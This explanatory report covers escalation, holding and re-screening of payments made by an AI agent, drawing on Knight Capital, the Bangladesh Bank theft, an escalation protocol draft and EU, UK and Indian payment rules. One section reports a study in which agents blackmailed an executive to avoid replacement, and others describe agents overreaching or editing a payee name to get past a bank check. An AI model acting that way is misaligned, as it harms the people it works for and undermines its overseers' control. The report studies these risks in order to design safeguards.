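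The deputy took over because the manager did not respond, and brought in the finance director because he lacked the information and authority to decide himself. The payment stayed on hold through both escalations, and would have stayed on hold until Monday if the finance director had also been unreachable.

Seniority should not make it easier to lift a hold. A fraudster might pose as an angry supplier and ring the finance director to hurry a payment. To lift the hold, she should need the same evidence as her deputy, and a second signature.

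### Knight Capital's unread e-mails

Knight Capital, a large US stockbroker, had almost an hour and a half of warning before its trading software failed on 1 August 2012, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight's order router divided customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In late July, Knight's staff installed new code on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one. That server still held an old program called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Knight had later moved the function that stopped Power Peg when an order was complete, so the program would now send orders endlessly. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on.

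Between 8:01 a.m. and the market opening at 9:30, an internal system at Knight sent a group of staff 97 e-mails that named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

After the market opened, the eighth server turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders to exchanges. In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It eventually lost more than $460 million, or roughly $10 million for each minute the router kept running.

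When the market opened, senior staff at Knight noticed a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the firm had not connected that limit to any control that could stop orders. The monitoring screen did not display the limit or raise an alarm, and heavy trading made its figures late and inaccurate.

Knight also had no procedure for staff to follow in such an incident. Its technologists tried to find the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg on those servers as well.

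The SEC concluded that either a procedure for monitoring the e-mails or a second person's check of the installation could have prevented the losses. It also found that the technologists needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the Market Access Rule.

The e-mails went to a group, set no deadline and had no effect on the router if nobody replied. If Knight had required a named person to clear each router error before 9:30, and kept the router disconnected until then, ignoring the e-mails would have delayed trading instead of allowing it. An invoice firm can apply the same default by holding a batch of payments until someone has explained every error its checks report.

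### The Bangladesh Bank theft

In February 2016 thieves stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank through its account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Several people noticed something wrong while at least some of the money could still be recovered, but their messages kept reaching organisations that were closed or slow to act.

The fullest public timeline is in *Bangladesh Bank v Rizal Commercial Banking Corp* (2022), a decision of the Supreme Court, New York County. Rizal Commercial Banking Corporation (RCBC) is the Philippine bank that received the money. The court took its facts mainly from Bangladesh Bank's complaint and assumed they were true in order to decide a motion, so they remain allegations.

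| Date in 2016 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 4 February | After closing time in Bangladesh, hackers send payment orders from the central bank's own system. The New York Fed rejects most or all of them for missing information, and the hackers correct and resend them that night |
| 4–5 February | The New York Fed pays $101 million and asks Bangladesh Bank about the orders |
| Friday 5 February | RCBC puts a hold on the receiving accounts in the evening, then lifts it after 45 minutes |
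| Saturday 6 February | Bangladesh Bank discovers the theft and tries to reach the New York Fed |
| Monday 8 February | Bangladesh Bank asks RCBC to freeze the money, but RCBC is closed for Chinese New Year |
| Tuesday 9 February | RCBC receives the requests at 9:11 a.m. and enforces a hold at 3:31 p.m. |

Accounts of the orders differ. *The New York Fed Came This Close to Stopping the $81 Million* (Bentley, 2016) reports that the New York Fed first rejected 35 orders because of their format, then paid five and stopped 30 when the hackers resubmitted them. According to the complaint, there were 36 orders, and the New York Fed paid one at the first attempt and four after the hackers had corrected them. In both accounts, a rejection returned to the sender helped the hackers fix their orders.

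The complaint also alleges that the hackers acted on the New York Fed's messages about the missing information. If so, the Fed sent its questions through a system the hackers could already use. A call to a named official at Bangladesh Bank on a number agreed beforehand would have avoided that system.

The New York Fed stopped the 30 orders because its sanctions software flagged them. The Daily Star's *How NY Fed fumbled over BB fund heist* reports that the flag was partly luck, because the receiving bank's address contained the word "Jupiter", which was also the name of an oil tanker. A person then reviewed the orders as a group and found them suspicious.

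In The Daily Star's *NY Fed responds, defends its role*, the New York Fed said it had asked Bangladesh Bank about the 30 pending orders on 4 February, then reviewed the payments it had already made and asked about them on 5 February. It said it had no general policy of reconfirming instructions from central banks, and that account holders were responsible for reading the notice it sent after each payment.

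In Bangladesh the weekend falls on Friday and Saturday. According to Bangladesh Bank's account in American Banker's *New York Fed Had 'Major Lapse' in Theft, Bangladesh Says*, staffing was thin and a printer error helped delay discovery of the theft until Saturday. Officials then called a number from the New York Fed's website but reached no one, and sent four emails and a fax. The New York Fed later set up a 24-hour emergency line for its roughly 250 account holders, according to a source quoted by Reuters journalists Das and Spicer.

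RCBC's own hold could have saved much of the money. According to an internal memo described by Fortune (2016), the bank lifted the hold around 7:30 p.m. on Friday, after the branch manager told her superiors that the transactions were legitimate. The complaint blames the then head of retail banking for its removal. The branch manager's lawyer said that at worst she had been negligent and naive, and that RCBC could not escape blame by singling out employees. In either version, the branch's own managers or their superiors could end the hold without independent evidence that the payments were genuine.

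When RCBC reopened on Tuesday, it had 790 messages waiting on SWIFT, the network that banks use for payment instructions. Its legal chief told the Philippine Senate that Bangladesh Bank had sent its stop requests in a free format with normal priority, so staff read them in sequence (Inquirer, *Dhaka bank sent 3 urgent messages*). She said RCBC would have responded promptly to an MT192, the standard code for a stop request (The Daily Star, *Stop payment orders from BB 'vague': RCBC*). The complaint also says someone had logged RCBC out of the SWIFT server on Sunday.

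RCBC's settlements department then forwarded the requests to the branch that held the accounts. Bangladesh Bank alleges that this alerted employees there, who moved the money on. The complaint lists transfers that day totalling about $58 million, and only $68,335.63 remained when the branch enforced the hold. By Bangladesh Bank's figures, then, more than two-thirds of the stolen $81 million was still in the original accounts when its requests arrived. RCBC's settlements staff needed the power to freeze the accounts before telling the branch.

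Another $20 million went to Sri Lanka, where the receiving bank questioned the order and returned the money. The thieves had misspelled "foundation" in the order. Bangladesh Bank's lawsuit against RCBC was still pending in April 2026, when the court sealed some of the evidence (*Bangladesh Bank v Rizal Commercial Banking Corp*, 2026).

The invoice firm should keep its bank's emergency number and the correct form for a stop request with its other escalation details. It should also know whether anyone at the supplier's bank can act over a weekend.

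### The Human Escalation Mechanism

*The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) proposes a protocol that would build many of these arrangements into the software that runs an agent. It is an individual Internet-Draft, a working document that one person has submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which has not adopted it as a standard. The current version is dated 5 September 2026 and expires on 5 March 2027.

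Under the draft, a controller outside the agent decides whether an action may proceed. When a trigger applies, the controller puts the session into a pending state and rejects every action that would change the item under review. The agent can still read records and plan, but it cannot turn the mechanism off.

The controller sends a signed request to the first person in a "designation chain", an ordered list of people who may decide. Each person has a time limit of at least 60 seconds. If the limit passes, the controller must notify the next person within 30 seconds. If it can't deliver the message, it moves on at once. For a chain of three people with 15 minutes each, the wait is at most about 46 minutes. Each person may ask once for an extension no longer than the original limit, which could extend the wait to 91 minutes, past the bank's cut-off.

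The operator must choose beforehand what happens when nobody responds. If the whole chain fails to answer, the controller suspends the item or ends the session. The draft allows automatic approval after a time limit in some cases, but never for actions the operator has classed as high-value, and the controller must reject any configuration that would allow it for those actions. The protection therefore depends on the operator classifying the Friday invoice correctly.

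A person can approve, approve with conditions, redirect the agent to another action, end the session, ask for more time or, in some cases, grant more resources. A manager's approval does not release a payment that the operator's other rules forbid. These options are not well suited to invoices. None lets the person pass the decision directly to someone more senior, as the deputy did on Friday. Ending the session also revokes the agent's authority for that session, which is excessive if the manager only wants to refuse one payment. She could instead redirect the agent to mark the invoice as disputed.

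The person signs the decision with a private key, and the controller rejects signatures from anyone outside the chain or for a request already resolved. The signature covers the request's identification number but not the action, so anyone relying on the decision must also verify the controller's signature on the original request and confirm that the request describes the same action. For a payment, the firm would have to include the account number in that request. In the basic procedure, one valid decision ends the pending state, so the firm would also need its own rule for a second approval.

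Each request must show the agent's current trust score and its trend. This could help a manager notice that an agent is getting worse, but a high score might make her less careful with a forged invoice. The draft leaves for later what a person in the chain must do and how to tell real from nominal oversight. An earlier version was also missing the text on time limits and most of the text on decisions. Sato restored both in the next version.

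### Whether agents ask when they should

Everything so far assumes that something starts the escalation. A firm could leave that to the agent, which would then make two kinds of error: going ahead when it should have asked, and escalating needlessly.

Both rates matter because most payments are routine. Suppose 100 of the firm's 10,000 monthly invoices need a person's attention. An agent that misses 20% of those and needlessly escalates 2% of the rest would escalate 278 invoices, of which 198, or about 71%, didn't need attention. It would also pay 20 invoices that should have gone to a person.

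In the Visa shopping benchmark described earlier, about 23% of all runs ended in an unjustified purchase. This is a rough measure of how often models fail to stop when they should, but the benchmark tested whether they declined to buy, not whether they asked a supervisor. *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering* (Vijayvargiya et al., 2025) tested asking more directly by removing details from programming tasks and letting agents question a simulated user. Asking improved performance by up to 74% compared with working without interaction, but the models had difficulty telling incomplete instructions from complete ones.

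Anthropic's 2026 tests of Claude Code measured both error rates, though these are for the separate classifier that checks the agent's actions. The classifier missed 17% of the 52 real cases of overreach mentioned earlier and needlessly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. If a similar check needlessly blocked 0.4% of the firm's invoices, it would cause about 40 needless holds a month. These rates come from programming work, and 52 cases are too few to estimate the miss rate precisely.

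An agent may also be more willing to ask if it expects the request to have an effect. *Adapting Insider Risk Mitigations for Agentic Misalignment* (Gomez, 2025) tested this using a scenario Anthropic devised, in which an agent can blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. The study covered ten models and 66,600 runs. With no countermeasure, agents blackmailed the executive in 38.73% of runs. When they had an escalation channel that guaranteed a pause and an independent review, the rate fell to 1.21%. Adding a compliance bulletin by e-mail lowered it to 0.85%.

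This is a reason for the invoice firm to give its agent a working way to report problems, so that the agent has an alternative to splitting a payment when it needs to get a bill paid. The evidence is indirect, because Gomez measured blackmail in one artificial scenario, not whether agents referred the right payments. Even with the channel, about one run in 83 ended in blackmail.

The gateway should therefore apply its triggers whether or not the agent asks. An agent that believes the forged email has no reason to raise a doubt, and an agent under an intruder's control may have instructions not to. The gateway can detect the new account number in either case. Sato's draft lets both the agent and outside rules start an escalation. It also requires a log entry whenever the rules stop an action the agent had expressed no uncertainty about. The firm could use those entries to count the agent's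 missed escalations, but it would need to check a random sample of released payments to find those that both the agent and the rules missed.

Attackers may also exploit escalation. Stephen T, an independent fraud practitioner, warns in a response to the FSB's June draft that attackers could generate many harmless requests to train reviewers to approve by reflex. In an example in Sato's draft, a reviewer's time per approval falls from 45 seconds to under three, and the controller blocks further approvals for 30 minutes. The block prevents careless approvals but also lets an attacker take a reviewer off duty, so a deputy has to be ready to take over.

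### Testing the path

A drill shows whether the arrangements work before a real fraud occurs. The invoice firm could plant a test invoice with a changed account number at 17:40 on a Friday, without warning the treasury manager. It would then record how long someone took to acknowledge the request and reach a decision, and whether that person could stop the payment. Other drills could be run on a public holiday, or with the manager's phone switched off so that the request has to reach a deputy.

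In the same response to the FSB, Stephen T recommends regular exercises in switching off agents, with a target for the time between the decision to switch an agent off and its complete deactivation. The exercise should confirm that the agent's credentials and open sessions no longer work and that any subordinate agents have also lost access. The response cites a 2026 survey by Wolters Kluwer in which about 34% of 230 US banking professionals named kill-switch procedures as the AI risk for which their institution was least prepared.

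The firm should include outsiders in its drills too. It can call its bank's emergency line on a Saturday and ask how staff there would handle a stop request. A similar call before February 2016 might have shown Bangladesh Bank that it had no reliable way to reach the New York Fed at weekends.

Monthly drills provide only limited evidence, because twelve in a row without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 22%, at 95% confidence. The firm can test the technical parts more often by sending an automatic message to each phone every day and checking that it arrives. This would quickly reveal a wrong number, but it wouldn't show whether a manager still reads her alerts.

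The gateway must be unable to release a test invoice, no matter who approves it. In October 2011, ten months before its larger loss, Knight Capital lost nearly $7.5 million because a trading desk mistakenly kept using test data from a weekend disaster-recovery exercise when the market opened on Monday. According to the SEC, Knight corrected that system and added a step to its checklist, but did not ask more broadly whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

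## Whether there is time to hold and re-screen a payment

Even if the right person answers an escalation at once, her decision may be out of date by the time the money leaves. Two managers can properly approve a payment on Friday that by Monday is unlawful, because a government has sanctioned the supplier, or fraudulent, because someone has changed the supplier's account number. The firm therefore has to check the payment again just before releasing it. Whether instant payments leave time for this depends on whether the firm or its bank holds the payment.

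### What can change after approval

Suppose the invoice firm has 2,000 suppliers and, as in the earlier example, changes 600 of their accounts a year. The average supplier's account then changes 0.3 times a year, and the chance of a change within t days of approval is

1 − e^(−0.3 × t / 365)

Over a three-day weekend, the chance of a change is about 0.25%. If all of the firm's 10,000 monthly payments waited that long, about 25 would be affected. Over 30 days, the chance is about 2.4%, or about 240 payments. If 2% of the changes are fraudulent, approving every invoice a month early would expose about five payments a month to fraud that the approvers could not have seen.

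The formula assumes changes happen at random. A fraudster who can read the firm's email may wait until both managers have signed, so the real risk after approval could be higher.

### What the gateway checks again

Re-screening can have three outcomes. The payment may pass, or a new fact may void the approvals, so that two people have to review the payment from scratch. The third possibility is that the check raises a question without settling it, in which case the gateway should hold the payment and leave the approvals in place until a person has the answer.

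| Check | Result that voids the approvals | Result that only holds the payment |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions lists | The supplier or its owner is on a list now in force | A name resembles one on a list |
| Payee name and account | The bank reports a mismatch that the approvers did not know about | The bank reports a near match, or doesn't answer |
| Fraud score | The score has crossed the firm's threshold since the approval | The scoring service is down |
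| Remaining authority | The agent's mandate has expired, or someone has revoked it | The payment would take a running total past its cap |
| Approved details | The hash of the instruction differs from the one the approvers signed | None, because any difference voids the approvals |

New signatures can fix most of these problems, but not a confirmed sanctions match. If the agent's mandate has run out, for instance, two managers can approve the invoice again and an employee can send the payment.

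A rise in the fraud score matters because the approvers never judged whatever caused it. For example, another bank may have reported since Friday that the account received stolen money. But a mismatch that the approvers have already investigated should not void their approval when it reappears. If the supplier trades under one name and banks under another, every check will produce the same warning, and the payment would never leave if each warning voided the approval. The firm can avoid this by storing each result, the time of the check and the version of the list with the approval, so that the gateway reacts only to new findings.

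The gateway must also run the checks in the right order, because a fact can change while the last check is still running. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error. To prevent it, the gateway locks the instruction, runs the slower outside checks, then compares the hash and releases the payment in a single step. If the sequence takes longer than a set time, such as 60 seconds, the gateway starts it again.

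### A sanctions listing on Saturday

Suppose the supplier really did change banks. The treasury manager and her colleague confirm the new account and sign the payment on Friday evening, for release at 09:00 on Monday. At noon on Saturday, an EU asset freeze on the supplier's majority owner takes effect. Nobody in the EU may then make money available to the owner, directly or indirectly, and paying a company the owner controls would normally count as doing so.

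| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Friday 18:20 | Both approvers sign, and the gateway finds no match on Friday's list |
| Saturday 12:00 | The asset freeze takes effect |
| Monday 08:58 | The gateway fetches the current list, finds a name like the owner's and holds the payment |
| 09:05 | A compliance officer compares the owner's date of birth and company records with the list entry |
| 09:15 | She confirms the match, so the approvals lapse and the payment stays blocked |

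The firm still owes the supplier for the goods, but it needs legal advice before it pays anyone. If the owner only shares a name with the listed person, the officer lifts the hold, Friday's approvals remain valid, and the payment goes out 15 minutes late.

The gateway would have missed the listing if it had compared only the supplier's name, because the list names the owner. It would also have missed the listing if it had reused Friday's copy of the list.

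An instant payment on Friday evening would have been lawful because the freeze did not yet apply. An ordinary transfer sent after the bank's cut-off is less straightforward because the money might not reach the supplier until Monday. As soon as the firm learns of the listing, it should ask the bank to stop the transfer.

### The ten-second limit

*Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (European Parliament and Council, 2024) has required banks in the euro area to let customers send instant transfers in euros since 9 October 2025. The supplier's bank must make the money available within ten seconds of the payer's bank receiving the order, at any hour of any day. If the payer's bank has no confirmation after ten seconds, it must restore the payer's account to its earlier state. Ten seconds is too short for anyone at either bank to investigate a €480,000 invoice.

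The ten seconds start when the bank receives the order, so they don't limit how long the firm can hold a payment in its own gateway. Under the EU's general payment law, a payer can normally withdraw a scheduled order only until the end of the business day before execution, although a business and its bank may agree otherwise. If the firm uploads an order on Friday for execution on Monday, its right to withdraw would therefore end on Friday evening, before the Saturday listing. The firm should keep the order in the gateway until Monday so that it can still stop the payment after the listing.

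Customers can also ask their bank to set a maximum for instant transfers, per payment or per day, and the bank must refuse any order above it. This gives the firm a second cap outside its own software. But the bank must let customers change the maximum at any time, so the firm has to make sure the agent's login can't be used to change it.

### Checking the payee's name

Banks must also offer to verify the payee before the payer authorises any transfer in euros, instant or not. The payee's bank compares the name with the account number. If they don't match, the payer's bank warns that the money might go to somebody else. If they almost match, it shows the payer the account holder's name.

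This check could expose the Friday fraud, because the account in a forged email probably belongs to someone other than the supplier. A fraudster could get around it by registering a company with a nearly identical name. The payer can also ignore the warning, because the bank is not allowed to use the check to stop them from authorising the payment.

The invoice firm could easily lose this protection without noticing. European Parliament and Council rules let businesses opt out when they submit many payments as a package, which a firm with 10,000 invoices a month may well do. The firm should stay opted in, or at least send payments to changed accounts individually.

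An agent could also defeat the check. After a near match, it might treat the difference as a spelling mistake, copy the name the bank supplied into the instruction and resubmit it, and the names would then match. If the approvers' hash covers the name as well as the account number, the edit voids their approvals and a person sees both names.

### Screening customers instead of transfers

Banks used to check both parties to an instant transfer against the sanctions lists while the transfer was under way. According to the Regulation's preamble, these checks flagged a very high number of transfers, the large majority of them harmless, and banks had to reject the flagged transfers because nobody could investigate them in time.

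The Regulation therefore requires banks that offer instant transfers to check their own customers against the EU's lists of people and organisations subject to asset freezes at least once a day, and immediately after any new listing takes effect. Neither bank may repeat that check on the payer or the payee during an instant transfer. Member states must set the maximum fine for breaking these rules at 10% of the bank's annual turnover or more.

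For the Saturday listing, this means the firm's bank checks the firm and the supplier's bank checks the supplier. If the agent sent an instant payment on Saturday afternoon, the firm's bank would not compare the supplier with the EU list. Whether the owner could use the money would depend on how quickly the supplier's bank had checked its customers and traced who owned them. The firm now has more reason to screen its suppliers itself, and it may do so as often as it likes because the ban applies only to banks and other payment providers.

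The ban also covers only screening for the EU's own asset freezes. A bank may still screen an instant transfer against American or British sanctions lists, or check it for money laundering, so it can refuse a payment that passed the firm's own EU screening.

In November 2024, the European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes common standards for bank supervisors in the EU, published two sets of guidelines on restrictive measures, the EU's term for sanctions. Under these guidelines, which have applied since 30 December 2025, banks and payment firms should assess where they are exposed to sanctions, set up their screening to fit that exposure, and have staff investigate the alerts. They should screen most transfers before the money reaches the payee, but instant transfers in euros follow the Regulation.

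In its September 2022 guidance, OFAC, the US Treasury office that enforces American sanctions, instead leaves each bank to decide whether and how to screen instant payments, based on the bank's own assessment of its risk. Payments between accounts at American banks generally carry less risk, since those banks should already have screened their customers. A payment that fits a customer's vetted history is also less risky than an unusually large payment or one to a new foreign payee.

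OFAC also encourages developers of instant payment systems to include exception processing, which takes a suspicious payment out of the automatic flow so that a person has time to investigate. The EU instead kept every transfer within the ten-second limit and removed the check that caused most of the problems. The American approach lets a person review a payment before it completes, but only if the system supports exception processing and the bank uses it. The EU's approach makes honest payments more predictable, but it relies more on each bank knowing its own customers.

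### Rules that let a bank wait

Some governments have given banks more time, or considered doing so, mainly to protect people whom fraudsters have tricked into sending money.

| Rule | Payments covered | Length of delay | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK delay power | Suspicious sterling payments within the UK, of any amount | Up to the end of the fourth business day after receipt | In force since 30 October 2024 |
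| Indian one-hour delay | ₹10,000 (roughly €100) and above | One hour | Proposed in April 2026, absent from the November draft |
| Indian trusted person | Above an amount the customer chooses | Up to one hour for the person to approve | Draft, planned for 1 July 2027 |
| Indian wait after a change of contact details | Online payments through non-bank operators | At least 12 hours | Final rule of 5 November 2026 |

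In the UK, a payment must normally reach the payee by the end of the business day after the bank receives the order, according to the Regulatory Policy Committee's opinion *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 IA*. HM Treasury's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* added up to three business days for payments that look like the result of fraud. If the bank receives an order on a Friday, it has until the end of Monday to establish reasonable grounds for suspicion. It can then hold the payment until the end of Thursday while it contacts the payer or others, but no longer than it needs for those enquiries. The bank must tell the payer about the delay, the reasons for it and what the payer needs to do, unless this would be unlawful.

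The power covers fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer, so it would cover the forged email but not an honest error, such as an agent paying an invoice twice. The bank must compensate the payer for any charges or interest the delay causes, even if it eventually makes the payment. On a £480,000 invoice, six days at the 10% interest assumed earlier would be about £789. The provision does not address other losses, such as those from a missed delivery, so the firm may have to bear them.

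In April 2026 the Reserve Bank of India's *Exploring safeguards in digital payments to curb frauds* (2026) proposed delaying some payments whether or not they looked suspicious. Banks would wait an hour before completing transfers of ₹10,000 or more by individuals, sole traders and partnerships, and the payer could cancel in the meantime. Payments to merchants and recurring payments would be exempt. The payer could also skip the delay for a particular transfer or payee, though the paper acknowledges that fraudsters might talk their victims into doing so.

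The draft rules of 23 November do not include that delay, Panda (2026) reports in *RBI looks to arm customers with a 'stop switch' for digital payments*. They do keep a role for a second person. The central bank's April paper proposed making a "trusted person" compulsory for transfers above ₹50,000 by customers who are 70 or over or have disabilities. The new draft makes this voluntary and lets customers set the threshold themselves, according to Business Standard's *'Stop switch', payment limits*. The trusted person sees the payment amount and the beneficiary and has an hour to approve. A Hindi-language report by Jagran (2026) adds that the bank cancels the payment if no approval arrives in time, and that transfers over UPI, India's main instant payment system, are exempt. The central bank set 14 December as the deadline for comments.

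This resembles dual authorisation for households. The April paper said one advantage was that the second person is unlikely to be under the same pressure from the fraudster as the account holder. It also proposed a 24-hour wait before any change of trusted person. The invoice firm could apply the same rule to its list of approvers, because a second signature offers little protection if a thief can add an accomplice to the list and have him approve a payment immediately.

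The draft's "stop switch" is less useful for automated payments. It lets customers block all new payments from their accounts, but Panda notes that existing recurring mandates and standing instructions would continue. If an agent pays under such a mandate, its owner would have to cancel the mandate separately.

Under a final rule in India, payment operators that are not banks must block online payments for at least 12 hours after a customer changes the phone number or email address linked to a payment method, as NDTV Profit's *RBI Consolidates Cybersecurity Rules, Prescribes New Safeguards For Non-Bank Payment Firms* (2026) reports. Small operators have until April 2028 to comply. The Reserve Bank of India describes a similar 12-hour period in Singapore after a customer sets up banking on a new device or adds a new payee. An invoice firm could hold every payment to a changed account for a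 day, which wouldn't make the payment late if the invoice is due after the hold ends.

### Time locks on crypto wallets

Nobody can order a blockchain to return a payment, so some users build a delay into the software that controls the money. A time lock accepts a transaction, publishes it and carries it out only after a set period, during which authorised people can cancel it.

Compound, a lending service on the Ethereum blockchain, published a widely copied time lock. Its code requires a delay of between two and 30 days. It stores a hash of the transaction and the earliest time it may run, and the transaction expires if nobody carries it out within 14 days of that time. A change that shortens the delay must also be submitted as a transaction and wait the full current delay. Without that rule, a thief could remove the lock and then take the money.

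Compound uses the lock for changes to its own system, where a two-day delay matters little. For payments, owners of Safe wallets (the kind Bybit used) can install an add-on called the Zodiac Delay Modifier. They choose the waiting period and can cancel queued transactions. This suits an AI agent, which can queue payments through the add-on while people keep direct control of the wallet. The add-on would not have prevented the Bybit theft, because it delays only transactions sent through it, and Bybit's signers approved the fraudulent transaction directly. A lock on every change to the wallet's code would have given someone time to decode the transaction and cancel it.

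A time lock only helps if somebody re-screens the payment before the period ends. Otherwise, the thief still gets the money two days later.

### What false alerts cost

Even accurate software produces mostly false alerts, because few payments go to sanctioned parties. Suppose one payment in 100,000 goes to a listed party, and the software flags every such payment and 1% of the rest. The invoice firm would get about 100 false alerts a month and one true alert every ten months. At €15 per review, it would spend about €15,000 to find each true alert.

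The holding rule can't exempt small payments, because paying a listed party is unlawful whatever the amount. But the firm can make screening cheaper by applying the EU's idea to its own records and screening suppliers instead of payments. If the software flags 1% of 2,000 suppliers, someone reviews those 20 once, for €300 in total. The gateway stores those decisions and raises a new alert only if the supplier's details or the list changes. It still checks before every release, but usually only has to confirm that nothing has changed. OFAC also encourages banks to consider AI tools that may reduce false alerts. A firm that uses one should test it with planted matches to make sure it doesn't dismiss real ones too.

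The European Parliament and Council gave no figure for "the large majority" of alerts that proved false. But they required banks to report each year the share of transfers they reject because of these sanctions, and the European Commission must assess by October 2028 whether daily screening has reduced needless rejections. Those figures should be a better guide than the 1% assumed here.

Delaying payments to prevent fraud involves a different calculation, since the firm or bank can choose which payments to delay. The Reserve Bank of India cites about 2.8 million reported frauds in 2025, worth ₹229 billion. It estimates that transactions above ₹10,000 account for 45% of reported cases but 98.5% of the value. If those shares held in 2025, the average loss from a fraud above ₹10,000 was about ₹179,000. Suppose an hour's delay stops one in five of these frauds, and the inconvenience of delaying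 an honest payment costs ₹5. The delay then saves an average of about ₹36,000 per fraud and is worthwhile if it holds up fewer than about 7,200 honest payments for each fraud. If the inconvenience costs ₹50, the limit falls to about 720.

The answer depends largely on the one-in-five success rate and the cost of inconvenience, both of which are guesses. Raising the threshold to ₹50,000 would still cover 92% of the value of reported fraud. If most honest transfers are smaller than that, the higher threshold would keep nearly all the benefit while delaying far fewer people.

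### When to use a slower route

Software can normally run all the checks in the re-screening table within seconds if it has current data. People are needed to decide whether the owner is the person on the list, to call the supplier and to judge whether an unusual payment makes sense. A payment that needs any of this work should wait in the firm's gateway, because sending it by a slower route would start the bank's process before the work was finished.

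Instant payment can give the firm more time for its checks. In the earlier timeline, the deputy had to decide before the bank's 18:30 cut-off or leave the invoice until Monday. Instant transfers have no cut-off. If the supplier answers the phone on Saturday, two approvers can sign then, and the supplier has the money ten seconds after the bank receives the order. The firm can therefore hold a payment until shortly before its deadline and still pay on time.

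The slower route gives the firm or its bank another chance to stop a payment after release. Suppose an ordinary transfer takes a day and adds a 30% chance of cancelling a fraudulent payment in time. The Friday invoice had a 2% chance of fraud, which a call that catches 90% of frauds reduces to about 0.2%. If 60% of any loss is unrecoverable, the extra chance is worth 0.002 × €480,000 × 0.6 × 0.3, or about €173. A day's interest costs about €132 if the invoice is already due, so the slower route is slightly better. For an invoice of the same size to an established account, with a 0.1% chance of error, the extra chance is worth only €86, so the firm should pay instantly. If neither invoice is due for another week, the slower route costs nothing and the firm should use it for both.

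## Who bears the loss when a payment is wrong

A firm's bank sometimes has to bear the loss when the firm can't recover money, although the calculations so far treat all such losses as the firm's own. For business payments in the United States, who bears the loss depends largely on the approval procedure the bank offered and whether the customer accepted it. Consumers have stronger rights to a refund. Lawmakers wrote most of these rules for payments that people make themselves, and it is often unclear how the rules apply to an agent's mistakes.

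### How Article 4A divides the loss

Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that American states have enacted, covers transfers that businesses make through their banks. The bank normally bears the loss if it carries out an order that the customer did not authorise. The current New York text, in the New York State Senate's *Authorized and Verified Payment Orders* (2026), gives the bank two ways to shift that loss to the customer:

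- The customer did authorise the order, or agency law (the rules on when one person's acts commit another) binds the customer to it.
- The bank and the customer had agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure for verifying orders. The bank must prove that it followed the procedure in good faith and obeyed any recorded instruction from the customer about which orders to accept.

In the second case the customer pays even if a thief sent the order. A judge decides whether the procedure was commercially reasonable by considering the customer's wishes, its usual payments, the alternatives the bank offered and what similar banks and customers use. If a customer refuses a reasonable procedure, chooses a weaker one and agrees in a record to be bound by orders that pass it, the weaker one also counts as reasonable.

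Public.Law's *Unenforceability of Certain Verified Payment Orders* gives the customer a further defence. The customer gets its money back if it proves that the order did not come, directly or indirectly, from anyone it had trusted with payments, anyone who got into its systems, or anyone who obtained the necessary information from a source it controlled. This seldom helps a firm whose employee's computer caught a virus, because the thief took the password from the firm, and the defence fails in that case whether or not the firm was at fault.

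Since June 2026, New York's definition of a security procedure has also excluded checks that only require an order to come from a known email address, IP address or phone number (New York State Senate, *Security Procedure*). A bank that pays because an email came from the finance director's usual address cannot shift the loss to the customer on that basis alone.

### The company that declined dual control

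Choice Escrow, a Missouri company, held money for property buyers until their purchases were complete. Its bank, BancorpSouth, offered dual control, with a separate login for each employee. Choice declined and signed a waiver. It also declined a daily limit on transfers.

In November 2009, after a warning about stolen passwords, Choice asked whether the bank could restrict transfers abroad. The bank said it could not block only foreign transfers and again recommended dual control. Choice replied that one employee was often alone in the office, so dual control would be hard "unless we all shared pass words". Four months later, a thief used a virus to steal an employee's login and imitate her computer, then sent $440,000 to Cyprus.

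In *Choice Escrow and Land Title v. BancorpSouth Bank* (2014), the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that Choice had to bear the loss. The judges accepted that passwords and recognition of the user's computer might no longer have been enough by 2010. But the bank had offered dual control to deal with that weakness, and Choice could have used it. Choice had two employees authorised to send transfers, so one could have entered a payment in the morning and the other approved it in the afternoon.

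Choice also argued that a reasonable procedure must include a person who reviews every order for anything unusual, but the Eighth Circuit rejected this. BancorpSouth had about 400,000 customers with current accounts, and its staff only routed orders that had already passed the security checks. The note on the stolen payment read "invoice:equipment", an odd purchase for an escrow company, but the court did not expect bank staff to remember every customer's business.

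The court thought it very unlikely that two employees would fall for the same scam. That assumes their mistakes are independent, but a fraudster who targets a company can email both of them. The judges' other argument for dual control is stronger. A thief with only one stolen login would have left a pending payment that nobody at Choice recognised.

Even with dual control, Choice would probably have borne the loss if thieves had obtained both logins and the bank had followed the procedure in good faith. Dual control benefits the customer by reducing the chance of losing the money in the first place.

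### The bank that ignored its own alerts

Patco, a small building company in Maine, used online banking mainly for its weekly payroll and had never made a payroll payment above $36,634.74. In May 2009 thieves used an employee's login and the answers to her security questions to make six withdrawals totalling $588,851. The bank blocked or recovered about $243,000.

According to the First Circuit's *Patco Constr. Co., Inc. v. People's United Bank* (2012), the bank's software scored each transaction's risk from 0 to 1,000. Patco's transactions usually scored between 10 and 214. The first theft scored 790, but a high score only triggered the security questions, and nobody at the bank reviewed it or called Patco. About 90% of the money in the six fraudulent orders went out, or nearly did, after that first alert.

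The bank had also made its security questions less useful. In 2008 it lowered the amount that triggered them from $100,000 to $1, so Patco had to answer them for every payment. This gave any program recording an employee's keystrokes frequent chances to capture the answers, and it meant that suspicious payments got no extra questions.

The First Circuit held that these failures together made the procedure commercially unreasonable. It sent the case back without deciding what duties Patco had or who finally had to bear the loss. The bank later settled by repaying Patco's remaining loss with interest.

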